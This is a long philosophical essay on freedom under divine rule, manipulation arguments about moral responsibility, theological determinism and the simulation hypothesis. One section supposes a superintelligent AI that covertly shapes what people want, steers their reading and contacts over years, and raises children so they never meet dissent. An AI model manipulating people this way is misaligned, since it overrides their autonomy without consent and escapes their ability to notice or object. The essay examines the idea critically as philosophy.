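The rabbis are arguing about whether a new kind of oven, made of tiles with sand between them, can become ritually impure. Rabbi Eliezer says that it cannot, and the majority disagree. He calls on a carob tree to prove him right, and it moves. A stream then flows backwards and the walls of the study house begin to lean, but nobody changes his mind. Finally a voice from heaven announces that Rabbi Eliezer is right about the law in every case. Rabbi Joshua stands up and answers with a line from Deuteronomy: "It is not in heaven." Another rabbi explains that God gave the Torah at Sinai, and that the Torah says to follow the majority. Later someone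 asks the prophet Elijah what God did at that moment. Elijah answers that God laughed with joy and said that his children had defeated him, according to the translation in COJS's *Babylonian Talmud Bava Mezia 59a-b*. In Sefaria's *Lo bashamayim hi*, God smiled rather than laughed.

Readers disagree about what the rabbis' victory means. Yeshivat Har Etzion (2024) takes the story to mean that the majority's view prevails even when it contradicts the truth as heaven sees it. On this reading, the rabbis were wrong about the oven but their ruling still stood, much as a court's judgment binds people even if the court is mistaken. The Posen Library's *Oven of Akhnai* takes Rabbi Joshua to imply that God handed over the authority to interpret the Torah along with the Torah itself. Some medieval commentators were less comfortable with the idea that God could lose an argument. Nissim of Kairouan, in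 the eleventh century, suggested that the voice was only a test of whether the rabbis would stand firm.

If the voice was not a test, God has given people a real power and does not take it back when they use it against him. The rabbis claim this power by holding God to God's own law, as subjects of a ruler bound by law ought to be able to do, and not by rebelling. Their reading of that law is bold, though, because the verse they cite about the majority begins with a warning not to follow it into evil.

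After God laughs, the rabbis burn everything that Rabbi Eliezer had declared pure, and excommunicate him. He has gained no freedom, and the majority can now ruin him while he has no appeal to heaven. This is Simpson's worry about the people as master. The scholar Jeffrey Rubenstein, whom My Jewish Learning (2024) quotes, thinks the harm to Eliezer is central to the story. In his reading, God accepts majority rule but will not accept it as an excuse for hurting someone with words.

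### Obedience as freedom

So far, the theist has defended God as a ruler who leaves people room to choose. Many believers think this defense misunderstands freedom, because it treats distance from God as something people should want.

Augustine, the North African bishop who did most to shape Western Christian thought on the subject, wrote in *On Free Choice of the Will* that we are free when we are subject to the truth. He was drawing partly on his own experience. In the *Confessions*, he describes wanting to change his life and being unable to, although nobody was interfering with him, because of habits he had formed by his own choices. Someone who wants only what is good does not have this problem. Augustine therefore thought that the saints in heaven, who can no longer take pleasure in sin, are freer than people who can. Mawson would disagree, since he thinks that this inability would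 make us less free, though it does not make God less free.

Pope John Paul II defended a similar view in his encyclical *Veritatis Splendor* (1993). He argued that human reason shares in God's wisdom, so God's law is not imposed on people from outside. On this view, a person who understands why she should keep her word is following both God's law and her own judgement. When she does not understand a command, she has to take it on trust, and her freedom then depends on whether she has good reason for that trust.

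The eleventh-century Sufi scholar al-Qushayri went further in his *Epistle*, arguing that real freedom means being perfectly God's servant. On this view, people who want money, reputation or comfort belong to whatever can give or deny them these things, while someone who serves only God is free of such masters. Al-Qushayri added that nobody becomes so free that he may ignore God's commands. The Egyptian writer Sayyid Qutb drew a political conclusion in *Milestones* (1964), arguing that people who submit to God alone stop being the servants of other people. But someone still has to say what God's law requires, and those people can become new masters.

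These accounts describe something real, since most people would call an alcoholic freer once she stops drinking, even though there are fewer things she is willing to do. But she has gained self-mastery, and the republican complaint was about being under someone else's power. Slaves have often chosen the good and become virtuous, and this did not free them from their masters. A believer can accept this and say that she doesn't want to be free of God, just as a happily married woman doesn't want to be single. That is a good reason for her not to mind God's power, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to submit to it.

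Augustine also thought that people damaged by sin cannot come to want what is good unless God changes their wills. If he was right, God gives people both the commands and the willingness to obey them.

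## Is a choice yours if someone else arranged it?

Suppose God changes a thief's will, as Augustine thought God must, and the thief returns what he stole because he now sincerely wants to. Nobody forces him, and he acts on his own judgement of what is right. But God arranged for him to judge that way, so he may not deserve the credit. Pettit's slave lives at his master's mercy, but his wish to escape is still his own. A being with power over what people want could remove that wish as well.

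### Black does nothing

*Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (Frankfurt, 1969) argues that a choice can be yours even if you could not have chosen differently. In its main example, as usually retold, a man called Black wants Jones to shoot Smith. Black prefers not to intervene unless he has to, so he waits to see what Jones decides. If Jones is about to decide against it, Black will use a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct control of Jones's brain to make sure that Jones decides to shoot and does. Jones shoots Smith for his own reasons, and Black does nothing.

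Jones could not have done otherwise, but he is as guilty as if Black had never existed. Frankfurt concludes that having no alternative excuses people only when it is part of why they acted.

Some philosophers reply that Jones had a small alternative. The course notes *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* explain that Black needs an early sign that Jones is about to decide against killing Smith, and that Jones could have given that sign. Frankfurt suggests that the sign might be a facial twitch. If so, the reply is weak, because a man's guilt for a murder can hardly depend on whether he could have twitched. The reply would be stronger if the sign were something Jones did on purpose, such as starting to make up his mind to spare Smith.

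Black is much like a master who never interferes because his slave never displeases him. Frankfurt even grants something close to Pettit's complaint when he writes of Jones, "What action he performs is not up to him." But Jones is still to blame for it. So someone can have complete power over you and, without using it, leave you fully responsible for what you do. A believer who thinks God would have stopped her from lying can still take credit for telling the truth, provided that God did not have to step in. This reasoning doesn't apply to the thief, because God did step in.

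### Professor Plum and Ernie

Black could have acted earlier, by giving Jones the desire to shoot. Derk Pereboom, an American philosopher, built an argument against compatibilism on cases like this. He is concerned with whether people deserve blame simply because they knowingly did wrong, even if blaming them would do no good. In each of his four cases, Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons:

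1. Neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain by radio. Just before he considers whether to kill White, they press a button that makes his reasoning more selfish, knowing that he will then decide to kill her. He would not have done so otherwise.
2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the start of his life to reason selfishly much of the time, which makes it certain that he will decide to kill White when the occasion comes.
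3. Plum's home and community trained him to reason this way when he was too young to prevent it, with the same result.
4. Plum had a normal upbringing in a world where determinism is true, and the past and the laws of nature make it certain that he will kill White.

Most people's first reaction is that Plum is not responsible in the first case. Pereboom sees no relevant difference between each case and the next, so he concludes that Plum is not responsible in the fourth either. In all four cases, causes beyond Plum's control determined what he would do.

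The argument works only if Plum meets the conditions that compatibilists set for acting freely. So in every case he wants to have the desire he acts on, and he sometimes lets moral reasons overrule selfish ones. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Pereboom uses invented numbers to show that Plum can still respond to reasons in the first case. The neuroscientists calculate that 15 units of selfishness will be just enough for him to kill White, and they supply exactly 15. If Plum had just heard about an unexpectedly large pay rise, 16 units would have been needed, and he would have spared White.

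Plum already had a character when the neuroscientists pressed the button, so he could complain that they made him act unlike himself. Alfred Mele's best-known case removes this complaint, because its agent never had an earlier self to override. A goddess, Diana, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years' time. She knows the state of the universe and its deterministic laws, and she assembles a fertilised egg in a woman, choosing its atoms so that it will grow into a man who brings the event about by an action of his own. The man, Ernie, grows up sane, well informed and unusually self-controlled. Thirty years later he thinks the action over, decides that it is best, and does it.

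The first premise of Mele's argument is that Ernie is not responsible for what he does, because of how Diana made him. The second is that his origin does not differ significantly from anyone else's in a deterministic universe. If both premises are true, nobody in such a universe is responsible for anything. Mele is undecided about the first.

### Accept it, or find a difference

Compatibilists can accept that the manipulated man is responsible. Michael McKenna recommends this in *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, working through the four cases in reverse order. In the fourth case, Plum is as complicated as anyone we know. He had a moral education, and he can feel remorse, gratitude and resentment. Assuming from the start that determinism excuses him would beg the question, so an open-minded reader should begin undecided about whether he is responsible. If the cases really are alike, she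 should also be undecided about the first one.

McKenna claims only that it isn't *clear* that the Plum with the altered brain is innocent, and he grants that our reaction to the button is some evidence. But he is right that showing that two cases are alike does not tell us which verdict to change. Pereboom largely agrees, since he calls his argument "not rationally coercive" and does not think that compatibilists who react differently are irrational.

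Other compatibilists argue that the cases differ, and several say the difference is the button the neuroscientists press. Turyn (2026), in *Masked Abilities and the Four-Case Manipulation Argument*, compares Plum to a glass packed in styrofoam. The glass is still fragile, but the packing stops it from breaking. Plum still has the ability to weigh reasons, but the neuroscientists stop it from working normally. We already excuse people on this ground, such as a paramedic who cannot reach a dying man because someone has handcuffed her to a streetlight. Determinism does not interfere with abilities in this way, since a glass is fragile even if the past and the laws of nature guarantee that it will never break. Buckareff, in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, goes further, arguing that what Plum does under direct manipulation isn't an exercise of his agency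 at all.

These are good reasons to excuse a man whose brain someone has just altered, but they give little reason to excuse Ernie. Diana gave him all his abilities, so she did not interfere with one he already had. To excuse him without excusing everyone else in a deterministic world, a compatibilist would have to say that Diana's intention is what excuses him, and some do. Fischer replies in *The Zygote Argument Remixed* (2011) by imagining ordinary parents who conceive a child with a very specific plan for what he will do at thirty. If he does it, their plan seems irrelevant to whether he is responsible.

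In *Natural Compatibilists Should Be Theological Compatibilists*, Cyr makes the same point about control. A small boy is tempted to snatch his sister's toy, realises that it would upset her and leaves it alone. If neuroscientists had designed the character of an exact duplicate, neither boy would have chosen his character, and both would have the same control over what they do. If one deserves credit, so does the other. Cyr also borrows an explanation of why we are tempted to excuse the designed agent. A member of a firing squad may feel less responsible because others fired too, but he is no less responsible. Similarly, we can blame Diana for arranging a murder and still blame Ernie for committing it.

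McKenna thinks that anyone who relies on a difference between the cases only puts off the problem, because an opponent can always rewrite the case to remove that difference. Gary Watson gave a general reason for this in 1999. Any conditions a compatibilist sets for acting freely must be ones that people in a deterministic world can meet. A powerful enough being, which Cyr points out could be God, could then create such a world on purpose, and the people in it would still meet the conditions. So a compatibilist has to accept that people can be responsible for choices that someone else planned in full.

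### If God decrees every choice

Theological determinism is the view that God determines everything that happens, including every human choice. Theists who hold it cannot use the free will defence in its usual form, because on this view God could have made people who always freely did right. The American theologian Jonathan Edwards defended a version of theological determinism in the 1750s. His chapter *Concerning the notion of Liberty, and of moral Agency* defines liberty as the "power, opportunity, or advantage, that any one has, to do as he pleases". By this definition, a person can be completely free even if God determined what would please them.

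Edwards's opponents objected that this makes God the author of sin. In *Freedom of the Will*, Edwards denies this if "author of sin" means that God sins. He accepts it, though he dislikes the phrase, if it means that God permits sin for wise and holy purposes and arranges things so that sin is certain to follow. He compares God to the sun, which isn't dark even though darkness always follows when it sets. In the same way, he argues, God isn't sinful even though people sin when he withdraws his influence.

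The comparison fails at an important point, because the sun does not decide to set. Nobody would excuse a nurse who turned off a patient's oxygen, knowing he would die, on the grounds that the death came from a lack of something. Edwards therefore also needs his claim that God has good enough reasons. His main example is the crucifixion, which he regards as a terrible crime by the people who carried it out but the most glorious of events as something God willed. The philosopher Peter Byrne, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theological Determinism*, objects that Saint Paul told people not to do evil so that good may come. A God who plans murders for the sake of some good seems to do just that. Edwards's answer is that arranging for an evil act is not itself evil if the purpose is good and whoever arranges it is the proper ruler of the world.

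He also points out that most of his opponents believed God knows for certain what people will do. If so, God created Judas knowing that he would betray Jesus. This is a fair reply to those opponents, but it shows only that they have the same difficulty.

The charge that God manipulates people is harder to answer. The philosopher Antony Flew said that an all-determining God would treat people as puppets and then blame them for what he made them do. Helm (2009), who defends the view that God determines everything, notes that his earlier remark against Flew was about determinism in general. The remark was that past events don't manipulate anyone, and that saying they do treats them as people. This is a good defence of ordinary determinism, but it doesn't help in God's case, because theists believe that God has intentions and plans.

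Hugh McCann offers a better defence, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He compares God to a novelist, who creates a character in the act of committing a murder rather than creating him first and then pushing him into it. If manipulation means working on someone who already exists, then God does not manipulate us. This distinguishes God from the neuroscientists with the button, but much less clearly from Diana, who also made the man whose act she planned. And unlike us, a novelist's characters don't exist, so she does them no harm. If they could suffer, they might well object to what she wrote, especially if she punished them for acts she had written for them.

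Could God fairly blame people for choices he arranged? Patrick Todd, whose examples Cyr discusses, describes two commanders in a Nazi death camp. Steffen orders a guard, Thomas, to sound the alarm if he sees prisoners escaping. Thomas does so, though he should have let them go, and Steffen is in no position to blame him. Jonas gives the same order to keep up appearances, but he secretly opposes the regime and picks Thomas as the man most likely to show mercy. When Thomas sounds the alarm, Jonas can blame him. So you can sometimes fairly blame someone for wrongdoing you helped cause.

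Like Jonas, Edwards's God hates the wrong act for what it is. But Jonas hoped that Thomas would spare the prisoners, whereas Edwards's God ensures that the sin happens and, all things considered, wants it to. That makes it much harder to see how God could complain about it. Pereboom suggests that believers could accept theological determinism and give up the idea that anyone deserves blame in the basic sense. They could still feel guilt, forgive one another and see God's punishments as a way of improving people. Critics doubt that repentance would mean much without the control that free will is supposed to give.

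### Is a planner worse than blind causes?

Edwards argued that something has to settle what people do, and that it is better for this to be an infinitely wise being than causes with no understanding or purpose. He added that people have no less liberty under such a being than under those causes. If determinism is true, he has a point. A girl whose parents carefully raised her to be kind may have been luckier than one who became kind through a series of accidents, but she is no less responsible for her kindness.

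Planners, unlike blind causes, can adjust to what people do. The philosopher Eddy Nahmias raised this point with Pereboom. If Plum had been a little kinder, the ordinary causes in the fourth case might not have been enough to make him kill, but the neuroscientists would presumably have increased the dose. Pereboom removes this difference by supposing that their equipment cannot supply more than 15 units. That saves his argument about determinism, but God or a superintelligence would have no such limit, so under either one a kinder Plum might still have killed White.

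The neuroscientists' readiness to turn up the dose is like Black's readiness to intervene in Frankfurt's case. If they never have to do it, it doesn't affect how guilty Plum is, but it does give them more power over him. He might have escaped the outcome of blind causes by being slightly different, but a determined planner would have made sure of it anyway. Plum can also complain that someone wronged him, as you could if your neighbour blocked your road but not if a landslide did. So Edwards may be right that a choice is as much yours under a planner as under blind causes, but you may still have a grievance against the planner.

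Florian Cova put cases like Ernie's to ordinary people. In Cova's *It was all a cruel angel's thesis from the start*, a goddess creates an embryo, knowing for certain that it will grow into a man called Bill who will kill his aunt for her money on his thirtieth birthday. She never interferes again. In other versions, Bill gives his inheritance to found a homeless shelter, or is conceived naturally. The study included 532 people who passed checks on attention and understanding. Across both acts, 88% of those who read that the goddess had designed Bill with certain knowledge of what he would do held him responsible. For the murder alone, the figure was 86%, compared with 98% when the goddess had no part in making him. For founding the shelter, the figures were nearly the same, at 91% with the design and 90% without it.

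A second study, with 1,111 people, separated the goddess's plan from determinism. Bill now finds a wallet containing $500 and either keeps it or returns it. In some versions the goddess designs him, and in others she merely foresees what he will do. Her knowledge is either certain or only good enough to give a 67% chance. Overall, 78% of those who read the version with both design and certainty held Bill responsible. The average scores for keeping the wallet, on a scale from −3 (not at all responsible) to 3 (fully responsible), were:

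| | Certain that he will keep it | 67% likely that he will keep it |
|---|---|---|
| The goddess designs Bill | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| The goddess only foresees what he will do | 0.92 | 1.11 |

These differences are small enough to be due to chance. Another group read the story without the goddess and gave an average of 1.25, which is reliably higher than 0.85. Cova suggests that the mere presence of a being who could have prevented the act may make Bill seem a little less responsible. If so, people respond more to the goddess having power over Bill than to how she uses it.

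Mele doubts that untrained people's judgements about such complicated cases mean much. Some participants may also have misread the story, since 18% of those told that the goddess had designed a murderer agreed that Bill had no control over the killing, compared with 1% of those told that she had not. But Cova can fairly reply that responsibility is an everyday idea and the argument was supposed to start from a verdict most people share. His results show that they don't share it about Ernie. The results are less informative about a God who decrees each choice as it happens, because Cova's goddess leaves Bill alone after his conception.

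Cova attributes the shelter result to people's tendency to believe that everyone is good deep down. When a designed man does something generous, they think it comes from his true self, but when he kills, they suspect another cause. Most of Cova's participants would probably credit the reformed thief for his honesty.

### An AI that shapes what people want

In B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two*, the founder of a planned community calls it the freest place on earth. Nobody is forced or punished, and everyone can do whatever they want, because he has had them conditioned from childhood to want only what they can have. Robert Kane, whom McKenna quotes, thinks these people lack free will in a deeper sense because their purposes are not their own. A superintelligence could run a whole society this way, leaving all of Berlin's doors open but making sure that nobody wanted to go through the wrong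 ones.

Such an AI could manipulate people without removing an option, penalizing it or misleading anyone about it, the three kinds of interference on Pettit's list. A law against only those three would therefore not stop the manipulation. If the compatibilist replies are right, people the AI had raised from birth could still be responsible for their actions, and could even deserve blame for crimes it had planned. They would also have a complaint against the AI, though it might have ensured that they never wanted to make it.

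Adults who already had values of their own would be closer to Plum in the first case, and even many compatibilists would doubt that their new choices were fully theirs. But the AI would not need a button that acted on their brains. Theo-Puzzles' *How Might Experimental Philosophy and Ethics Help to Solve the Problem* (2022) describes a manipulator who adjusts the background to someone's reasoning, and perhaps her surroundings, so that she reasons well and acts voluntarily but still does what the manipulator intended. An AI that chose what a woman read and whom she met could change her over several years, and she would never notice anything to object to.

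Lynne Rudder Baker's account of free will, as described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests a test that depends partly on whether a person would still have made the choice if she had known where her wish to make it came from. A woman who learns that an AI steered her towards the piano may be delighted and keep playing, but if she learns that it also steered her away from voting, she may register to vote. The test would protect people only if the AI told them what it was doing. Even then, they could pass the test because the AI had also shaped how they felt about being steered.

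Asking people before changing their wishes would be safer. A smoker who asks an AI to rid him of his craving is like Andrea giving Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard, because the AI is carrying out a decision the smoker made while his wishes were still his own. Children cannot give such consent, and parents shape them without it. But parents die, their neighbours disagree with them, and most children eventually meet someone who thinks their upbringing was mistaken. An AI that raised everyone could prevent children from ever meeting such a person.

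## Why act as a free agent if the world is determined or simulated?

A student becomes convinced that the laws of nature, God or a machine settled all her choices long ago. She has an exam tomorrow and wonders whether to revise. She thinks that if she is going to pass, she will pass anyway, and if she is going to fail, revising will only waste the evening. Ancient philosophers called this the idle argument, and their example was a sick man who sees no point in sending for a doctor.

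### Determined is not the same as fated

The student has mistaken determinism for fatalism, the view that some things will happen whatever anyone does. If determinism is true and she passes, it will probably be because she revised, and she will have revised because she thought it over and decided it was worth the trouble, so her thinking is one of the causes of the result. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus answered the idle argument in much this way, saying that a sick man may be fated to recover as a result of sending for the doctor.

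Fatalism can still be true of particular outcomes if someone ensures them. In Frankfurt's example, Black would have ensured the murder whatever Jones was inclined to do. If a superintelligence had picked the winner of an election and would alter as many votes as necessary, campaigning could not change the result. Such a planner gives people a better excuse for not trying than determinism does. But the excuse is limited, because the planner may let the campaigners decide whether to lie to voters.

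### Deciding under the idea of freedom

A convinced fatalist still has to decide what to eat for breakfast. She can't just wait and see what the past has determined her to eat, because waiting is also a decision.

Kant makes a related argument in *Groundwork for the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785). He says that a person who reasons cannot think of her judgements as the work of an outside influence. If she believed a drug was making her suspect her brother of theft, for example, she would stop treating the suspicion as a conclusion she had reached. The same goes for reasoning about what to do. She can therefore act only "under the idea of freedom", and Kant infers that she is bound by every law that would bind a really free being. He adds in a footnote that he therefore does not have to prove that anyone is in fact free.

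Kant thinks we can see ourselves from two standpoints, as parts of nature governed by its laws and as beings who respond to reasons. A scientist who predicts that a woman will break her promise describes her from the first standpoint, but the woman still has to decide, from the second, whether to keep it.

Kant's argument shows that we have to think of ourselves as free when we decide, which isn't evidence that we are. That may be enough for someone making a decision, since she has to decide either way. But it isn't enough for a judge who is about to punish her, because what she deserves depends on whether she is free, not on whether she has to think so. Kant also rules out only *consciously* taking direction from outside, so a being could still threaten her freedom by changing her reasoning without her noticing, though this wouldn't undermine his argument.

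According to *Closing the door on the belief in ability thesis*, nearly everyone in the free will debate agrees that rational deliberation requires some belief in freedom. Some philosophers think you must believe in a freedom that determinism would rule out, while others think it is enough that you don't yet know what you will do.

A puzzle from the philosopher Peter van Inwagen suggests that ignorance is not quite enough for deliberation. A man in a room with two doors knows that one of them is locked, but not which. He can consider which door to try, but it would be odd for him to deliberate about which door to leave by. Pereboom therefore adds that a person who deliberates must believe she would normally take whichever option she judged best, because she judged it best. The man does not believe this about the doors, but a determinist can believe it about her breakfast, so she can deliberate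 without contradicting herself.

Some critics of Pereboom imagine a woman who believes that manipulators will cause whatever decision she makes. She seems to meet Pereboom's conditions for rational deliberation, but the critics doubt that she could deliberate rationally. *Pereboom's Defense of Deliberation-Compatibilism* (2019) objects that he cannot explain why deliberating makes sense in some cases and is irrational in others. But it seems to matter how the manipulators work. If they act through her reasoning, it still makes a difference to what she does, so she would be wise to reason well. If they will step in whenever she reaches the wrong answer, her reasoning is pointless.

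### Does blame have to wait for metaphysics?

In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), the English philosopher P. F. Strawson says he does not know what the thesis of determinism is. He still thinks he can show that it doesn't threaten blame.

If someone treads on your hand, it may hurt just as much whether he did it by accident or out of contempt, but you will resent the contempt far more. You drop your resentment if you learn that somebody pushed him or that he hadn't seen your hand. You also drop it if he is a small child or seriously deranged, because you stop expecting goodwill from him and start thinking about how to manage or treat him, which Strawson calls the objective attitude. Determinism doesn't imply that everyone acts by accident or is deranged, so it doesn't give us the usual grounds for excusing people.

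Strawson also thought that believing in determinism would never make resentment and gratitude fade. As The Open University explains, he considered it "useless" to question these attitudes, because they are part of the framework of any recognisably human life. *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals* describes two common readings of this argument and argues that neither fits his text well. The first is that people are simply incapable of giving these attitudes up. That would be a weak defence, since many people can't help fearing harmless spiders, and this doesn't justify their fear. The second is that we cannot condemn a whole practice using ideas, such as fairness, that come from the practice itself. This defence is better, but it still lets us use some parts of the practice to criticise others.

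Pereboom would keep deliberation but drop the idea that wrongdoers simply deserve blame. According to *Précis of Derk Pereboom's Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life*, his 2014 book develops a forward-looking form of responsibility. We can tell a thief that he did wrong, ask him to make amends and try to change how he behaves. If he is dangerous, we can lock him up, much as we quarantine someone with an infectious disease, but we would then owe him decent conditions, because a person in quarantine has done nothing to deserve confinement.

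Critics fear that this would undermine morality and leave society unable to deal with crime, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility*. *Is Morality Open to the Free Will Skeptic?* argues that free will sceptics should stop making moral claims about people altogether, because they would otherwise be using moral words in new and confusing senses. That seems too strong, since anyone who deliberates has to think that some options are better than others, and "it would be better not to steal" makes sense whether or not thieves deserve to suffer.

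Strawson and Pereboom disagree about what we may feel towards a thief, but neither gives the student a reason to skip her revision. Strawson also says that if your attitude to someone is wholly objective, you may talk to him and even negotiate with him, but you cannot reason with him. A superintelligent ruler might see all of us this way, as people to train, cure and handle, and might keep us in excellent health without ever reasoning with us.

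### Bostrom's three possibilities

A simulated world might be determined as well, but somebody would also be running it. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, argues that at least one of these is true:

1. Almost no civilisations at our level survive to become "posthuman", meaning that they acquire most of the technology that physics allows.
2. Almost no posthuman civilisations run many simulations of people like their ancestors.
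3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

The argument depends on how cheap simulations would be. Bostrom estimates that simulating the entire mental history of humanity would take between 10³³ and 10³⁶ operations. A computer with the mass of a large planet might perform 10⁴² operations a second, so it could do the job in a millionth of a second or less. Let *p* be the share of civilisations that become posthuman, *i* the share of those that are interested in running such simulations, and *n* the average number that each interested civilisation runs. If each simulation contains about as many people as one original history, the share of people who are simulated is:

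*p* × *i* × *n* / (*p* × *i* × *n* + 1)

Suppose that one civilisation in 100 survives (*p*), one survivor in 100 is interested in running simulations (*i*), and each of those runs a million (*n*). Then *p* × *i* × *n* is 100, and 100/101, or about 99%, of all people are simulated. If only one survivor in 10,000 is interested, the product falls to 1 and the simulated share to 50%. Because *n* could be enormous, the share is low only if *p* or *i* is close to zero.

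Bostrom then says that if you know what share of people are simulated, and have no other evidence about whether you are, your confidence that you are simulated should equal that share. Likewise, if 30% of people carry a gene that has no noticeable effects, you should be 30% confident that you carry it. He suggests dividing our confidence roughly evenly among the three possibilities, rather than concluding that we are in a simulation.

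He also assumes that a computer could be conscious if it copied the workings of a brain in enough detail. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith suspects that consciousness may need the biology itself. Summers and Arvan argue in *Two New Doubts About Simulation Arguments* (2021) that, on some theories of consciousness, people could perhaps live in a simulation only as brains in vats, which is much less likely. The philosopher David Chalmers replies to Godfrey-Smith in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously* (2024). If there is a 10% chance that conscious simulated people are possible, and an independent 10% chance that others would create them in large numbers, there is still a 1% chance that most people like us are simulated. Chalmers himself puts the chance that we are in a simulation at at least 25% or so.

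### Would a simulated life be worth living?

In *The Matrix as Metaphysics* (2003), Chalmers argues that if we have always lived in a simulation, our tables and hands are real and made of bits. If physicists discovered a layer of computation beneath electrons, we would conclude that electrons are made of something more basic, not that they don't exist. If someone set up that computation on purpose, that would explain where the world came from, but wouldn't make it any less real.

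The obvious objection is that a brain in a vat may falsely believe it is walking in the sun when it is in a dark laboratory. Chalmers replies that if Descartes was right, and our minds are outside space, then our minds have never been in the sun either, even though we have. Whether such a belief is true depends on the world that the mind perceives and acts on. But someone whom scientists connected to a simulation only yesterday is deceived, because her word "table" still refers to the tables she grew up with.

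The philosopher Terence Horgan objects that experience presents us with real space, which a simulation would lack. In *The Simulation Hypothesis*, Chalmers compares space to colour. Apples probably don't have the simple, glowing redness they seem to have, yet they are still red. Similarly, if something in the computer does everything we expect space to do, Chalmers would call it space. Many physicists would probably accept this, but it will not satisfy anyone who thinks we are directly aware of what space is.

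If a simulated world is real, so are most of the things that make life in it good. Chalmers claims that life in a simulation is roughly as good as life in an unsimulated world with the same structure and minds. Nozick's experience machine offers only the experience of having friends, so it is a poor guide to a lifelong simulation full of other people.

If we live in a simulation, the other people in it might not be conscious. In *The Simulation Hypothesis, Social Knowledge, and a Meaningful Life*, Helton (2023) argues that simulators might prefer to give only one person a mind, because this would take fewer resources or cause less suffering. If your husband has no mind, he has never loved you. Chalmers accepts that this would be very bad, but doubts that it is likely. Suppose there are a million simulations with one conscious person each, and a single simulation with a billion. A randomly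 chosen conscious person is then a thousand times more likely to be in the large simulation than in any of the small ones.

Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation*, also worries that we might be in a small simulation, one that contains only one city or that started ten years ago with our memories already in place. Chalmers replies that faking a man's memories of a long conversation with a friend in California would require something close to a simulation of the friend, and then of the friend's friends. He still allows at least a one in ten chance that, if we are in a simulation, it is small.

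Schwitzgebel also worries about who runs the simulation. If the simulators can create a world, they can presumably cure a child's fatal disease or give Hitler a heart attack, and they haven't. He argues that a child's death by murder or neglect is worse than the same death by accident, so a world with such simulators is worse than one with the same suffering and nobody in charge. Chalmers says that this is a problem for any creator. That is true, but believers start with reasons to think their creator is good, and nobody has any such reasons about a simulator. Chalmers also suggests that even an imperfect creator may offer some hope of an afterlife.

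### An unseen ruler

According to Bostrom, simulators could monitor everything that happens here, including what we believe. If someone noticed a flaw in the simulation, the simulators could edit her brain, or go back a few seconds and run the scene again. They could break the laws of physics, give us false memories, reward or punish us after death, or end the world. Simulators who knew they had such power would dominate us in Pettit's sense. They need not be wise or good, and Chalmers told Nautilus that our simulator "might just be a teenage hacker in the next universe up".

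Simulators' power over us does not seem to give us a new duty to obey them. Creating us would not be enough to give them a right to our obedience, and we don't know what they want us to do. They would also lack authority on Raz's theory, since we cannot even know that they exist. We would still have our duties to each other, at least if Chalmers is right that a simulated world is real, because a lie would still deceive a real friend and a car theft would still leave a real neighbour without a car.

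We might have a duty not to provoke the simulators. The New York Times published an argument that scientists should not test whether we live in a simulation, because the simulators might shut it down if we found out. Slate Star Codex's *Don't Fear The Simulators* (2019) replies that simulators powerful enough to create a universe, and alert enough to notice the moment we found out, would hardly have missed a warning in a major newspaper years earlier. They would also presumably have run many other worlds whose scientists had the same idea.

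Bostrom thinks uncertainty about being simulated might make everyone behave better. Our simulators cannot be sure they are not simulated themselves, so they too have to consider that someone may punish them for how they treat us. The same is true at every level, including the one that is not simulated. The argument works only if simulators tend to reward kindness, and they might instead reward cruelty, obedience or nothing.

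### Playing to the gallery

The economist Robin Hanson gives more specific advice in *How To Live In A Simulation* (2001). He assumes that future people will mostly run simulations for entertainment, and pictures one that contains only a party at the turn of the millennium, which a visitor from the future has come to enjoy. If you were a simulated guest and wanted to go on existing, you would try to stop the visitor from leaving or getting bored. You would have no reason to save for retirement or help the poor in Ethiopia, because the simulation would include neither.

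We don't know that we are at such a party, but Hanson thinks even a small chance of living in a simulation should influence us a little. He says that, other things being equal, we should care less about other people, live more for today, be entertaining, and keep the famous people around us interested, since a simulator may be playing one of them. We should also live in ways that simulators who like to play God would find praiseworthy.

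Hanson's advice is almost the opposite of Kant's, because it tells people to choose their actions for how they look to a possible audience. It is also hard to follow, since his ways to be dramatic include both violence and heroism, and he admits that we would have to guess what the simulators consider moral.

There is very little reason to follow the advice to care less about others. Chalmers puts the chance that we are in a simulation at 25%, and the chance that it is then a small one at 10%. Even if nobody else in a small simulation is conscious, the chance that the people you could help are not conscious for this reason is only 0.25 × 0.10 = 2.5%. A gift that would otherwise do 1,000 units of good would then do 975 on average. If we keep the 10% but use Schwitzgebel's highest estimate of 1% for living in a simulation, it would do 999. Bostrom thinks we should go on making plans for tomorrow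 much as before, since the world we see is the best evidence of how our simulators have set it up.

### Does acting as free ever lose?

There is a tempting argument that we needn't settle any of this. Either your choices matter or they don't, and you can either act as a free agent or give up. With some invented amounts of value, the possibilities are:

| | Your choices matter | Your choices do not matter |
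|---|---|---|
| You act as a free agent | 100 | 0 |
| You give up | 20 | 0 |

Acting as a free agent is better if your choices matter and no worse if they don't, so it seems you should do so however unlikely you think it is that they matter.

The student's revision makes a difference even in a determined world, so determinism alone does not put anyone in the right-hand column. But the zero for acting as free in that column may be too high, because acting as a free agent takes effort. Suppose we subtract 10 units for the effort. Acting as free is then worth 90 if your choices matter and −10 if they don't. If *m* is the probability that they matter, acting as free is worth 100*m* − 10 on average and giving up is worth 20*m*. Acting as free is therefore better only if *m* is above 12.5%.

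Wasted effort is no loss if choices fail to matter because nothing is worth anything. Nor is it a loss if you have no control even over how hard you try, because you could not have saved yourself the effort. The loss is real only when someone has fixed the result and left the effort up to you, as with the campaigners in the rigged election. If they cared only about who won, they would do better to stay at home. But then at least their choice of how to spend the day matters, and they should make it as free agents.

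Another objection is that people can't believe something just because believing it would benefit them. A man offered a thousand pounds to believe that he is free may want to believe it but be unable to. But the table is about what to do, and he can revise for an exam while doubting that he is free. If Kant is right, he can hardly avoid acting as a free agent, because even deciding to give up would be a decision made under the idea of freedom.

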